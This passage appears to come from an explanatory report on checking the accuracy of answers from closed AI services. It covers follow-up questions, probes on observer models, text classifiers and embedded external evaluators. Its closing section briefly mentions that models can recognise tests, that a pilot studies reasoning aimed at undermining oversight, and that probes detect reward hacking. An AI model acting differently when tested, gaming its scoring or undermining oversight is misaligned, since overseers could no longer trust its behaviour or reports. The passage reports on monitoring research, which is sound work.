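On Natural Questions, the AUROC was about 0.95 for the Llama models and 0.68 for the GPT models, so results on open models are a poor guide to what a customer of a closed service can expect. The method was most useful for mathematics and code, where the alternatives often did little better than guessing, although a customer can usually check code by running it.

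If a service returns no probabilities, the operator can estimate them by asking each question several times and counting the replies. In a test with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. However, checking a single answer with 50 questions and ten samples of each would take 500 replies.

In the earlier example, one 20-token follow-up question took 4% of the computation used to answer, so 50 would take about 200%, even if the service reuses its processing of the conversation. Sam and colleagues describe the extra computation as minimal because a service can process all the questions in parallel, but that shortens the wait without reducing the computation. Fewer questions may be enough. With Llama 8B on SQuAD, five to ten questions gave an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.949 for the full set.

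A predictor trained on one model's replies to follow-up questions also transfers to another model better than an activation probe does, because both models answer the same questions. A predictor trained on Llama 8B's replies scored 0.830 on the 70B model's SQuAD answers, compared with 0.894 for one trained on the 70B model's replies. The single confidence question, which needs no training, scored 0.782.

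The replies may also reveal that a service has quietly replaced its model. Sam and colleagues could tell Llama models of different sizes apart almost perfectly, and could tell 4-bit versions from full-precision ones with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. They trained their classifiers on examples from both models, but a customer would have no examples from the new model before the switch. The customer could save replies to a fixed set of questions, ask the same questions later, and test whether a classifier can tell the old replies from the new ones.

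### Probing a model that reads the answer

An operator can also run an observer model, a second model that reads the target model's text, and probe the observer's activations. *Grounding Probes* tests this on RAGTruth, a collection of responses that six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators marked every passage that the documents didn't support, and a response with any such passage counts as an error.

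The observer reads the documents, the question and the response in one pass, without generating any text. The program averages the observer's activation vectors at a middle layer over the tokens of the response, compresses the average to 512 numbers, and applies a linear classifier. Compression keeps the classifier from memorising its training examples. Without compression, the classifier for a 14-billion-parameter observer scored 0.9995 on its training responses but only 0.801 on new ones. With compression and the same training settings, it scored 0.894 on the new ones.

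With the probe, the four observers, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.879 and 0.894 on 2,700 test responses. When the researchers instead asked the same observers whether any part of a response lacked support, and used the probability of "Yes", the scores were between 0.418 and 0.728. The probe scored at least 0.166 higher for every observer.

The probe's lead over the question overstates what the observer's activations add, because the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while the question used no training and only one, untuned wording. On Llama 3.1 8B, the question did worse than chance, which suggests that the wording didn't suit the model.

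A fairer comparison is with LettuceDetect, a 396-million-parameter text classifier that was trained on the same annotated collection and scored 0.864. The best probe scored 0.030 higher, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.045. Averaging the two monitors' outputs gave 0.924, higher than either alone, so they seem to miss partly different errors.

The probe did less well on the two closed models considered separately. With the largest observer, it scored 0.811 on GPT-4's responses and 0.824 on GPT-3.5's, compared with 0.767 and 0.731 for LettuceDetect. Each model had fewer than 50 faulty responses in the test, so these figures are uncertain. A new target model doesn't seem to require a new probe, because leaving one of the six models out of training lowered the score by at most about 0.02. But all six models date from 2023, and newer ones may make errors that are harder to spot.

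These scores are much better than those in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison, where almost no detector worked on RAGTruth. One likely reason is the large set of human-labelled responses from the same collection, though the studies also used different target models.

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) use smaller readers and more elaborate measurements. The most important of their 18 kinds of measurement is how strongly each part of the reader's attention draws on the source document while the reader processes the answer. They tried seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the best AUROCs on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837. A 3-billion-parameter Llama slightly outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one.

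Some of the measurements, such as word overlap with the document and a score from a separate hallucination detector, hardly depend on the reader, so they could make the seven systems look more alike than the readers are. In one of the classifiers, however, attention measurements accounted for over 88% of the total importance assigned to the inputs.

A small reader may do well because comparing an answer with a document takes little world knowledge. Xiao and colleagues found that knowledge mattered a good deal when their predictors judged exam answers without a document. Singh and colleagues saw a slight effect of this kind on medical questions, where AUROC rose from 0.974 with the smallest Qwen reader to 0.990 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

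On a collection absent from training, their readers' balanced accuracy was only 0.733 to 0.768, which was 5 to 8 percentage points below that of MiniCheck, a model that checks claims using only the text. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to training on documents cut to 1,200 characters, whereas those in the new collection averaged about 3,000. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck scored 0.663 in the tests reported in *Grounding Probes*, far behind the observers. Training on similar material seems to matter more here than reading activations.

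Observers also lose most of the compute savings of ordinary probes, because they have to process the text from scratch. For an exchange of 500 tokens, a 3-billion-parameter observer needs about 3 trillion operations, or 4% of what Llama-3.3-70B needs to answer. A text monitor of the same size needs about as many operations to read the same text and give a one-word verdict.

### What an observer cannot recover

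An observer's activations depend only on the text and the observer's own weights, so it has no more information about the target model than any other black-box monitor. It needs no more information to detect a contradiction between the source document and the answer, such as a bridge opening dated 1932 in the document and 1923 in the answer, because its input includes both.

But suppose the target model, given no document, answers that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. The observer can't distinguish a recalled fact from a guess, and can judge only from its own information about Johnston and how obscure she seems. Singh and colleagues justify their approach by arguing that hallucination depends on how well an answer matches its source. That argument works for summaries and document searches, but an answer from memory has no source to compare it with.

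It is less clear how many errors an observer misses for this reason. Ashuach and colleagues found only a small advantage for probes on a model's own activations, but their probes read only the question, so the comparison doesn't show what an observer would lose when judging a finished answer.

For responses based on documents, using an observer's activations instead of those of the model that wrote the response may sacrifice very little accuracy. *Grounding Probes* reports that its new probe, with the largest observer, scored 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's responses, compared with 0.824 for ReDeEP, an earlier method that reads the writing model's own activations. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled responses, whereas ReDeEP's score is built from preset measures of how the model uses the document. A fair test would train a probe on each model's own activations with the same labels.

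Follow-up questions can reveal information that observers can't get, because the target model's replies depend on its own weights. If the model guessed Portland, it might be less likely to answer yes when asked whether it can explain its answer. But a model that has learned a false fact will probably give replies consistent with it. An observer that has learned the correct fact would catch that error, so it could make sense to use both methods to check answers from memory.

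### Access by arrangement

A developer could run a probe itself and return the score with each answer. This would reveal little about the model's design, because the customer would receive one number per answer instead of the activations. The customer would still need labelled answers from its own work to choose a threshold, and would need to be told when the model or the probe changes. Because developers benefit when their models look reliable, someone else should check how well the score detects errors.

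Outside evaluators are the obvious people to do that, but developers have mostly given them text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues for placing evaluators inside the companies. This could give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls, since sensitive material would not have to leave the developer's systems.

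Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that checking only the final version of a model is not enough, partly because models can recognise tests. Researchers have tried to detect this recognition from activations.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*, reports that the six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. If those teams can read activations, METR probably can too. This is plausible because Anthropic's researchers examined activations before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, but "employee-like"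 access does not necessarily include reading activations.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require the removal of information in narrow categories, including details of its model architectures. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a removal was justified. The removal rule could affect a report on probes, because the layer a probe reads and the length of its vectors could count as architectural details.

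OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". One of the pilot's questions is whether reasoning relevant to undermining oversight would be detectable, which researchers could study using text, activations or both. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. It is unclear from either description whether the assessors can read activations.

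Goodfire seems the most likely to need activations. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Goodfire therefore knows how to use activations, but the paper doesn't show what OpenAI lets it see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Access to activations is therefore possible but unconfirmed at both companies.

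These arrangements address the risks of the models as a whole and give customers no way to check a particular answer. But an evaluator who can read a closed model's activations could measure how many errors a probe catches that follow-up questions and an observer miss, and publish only that figure. If the figure were small, customers could rely on the substitutes without losing much, but if it were large, they would have good reason to ask the developer for a probe's score with every answer.
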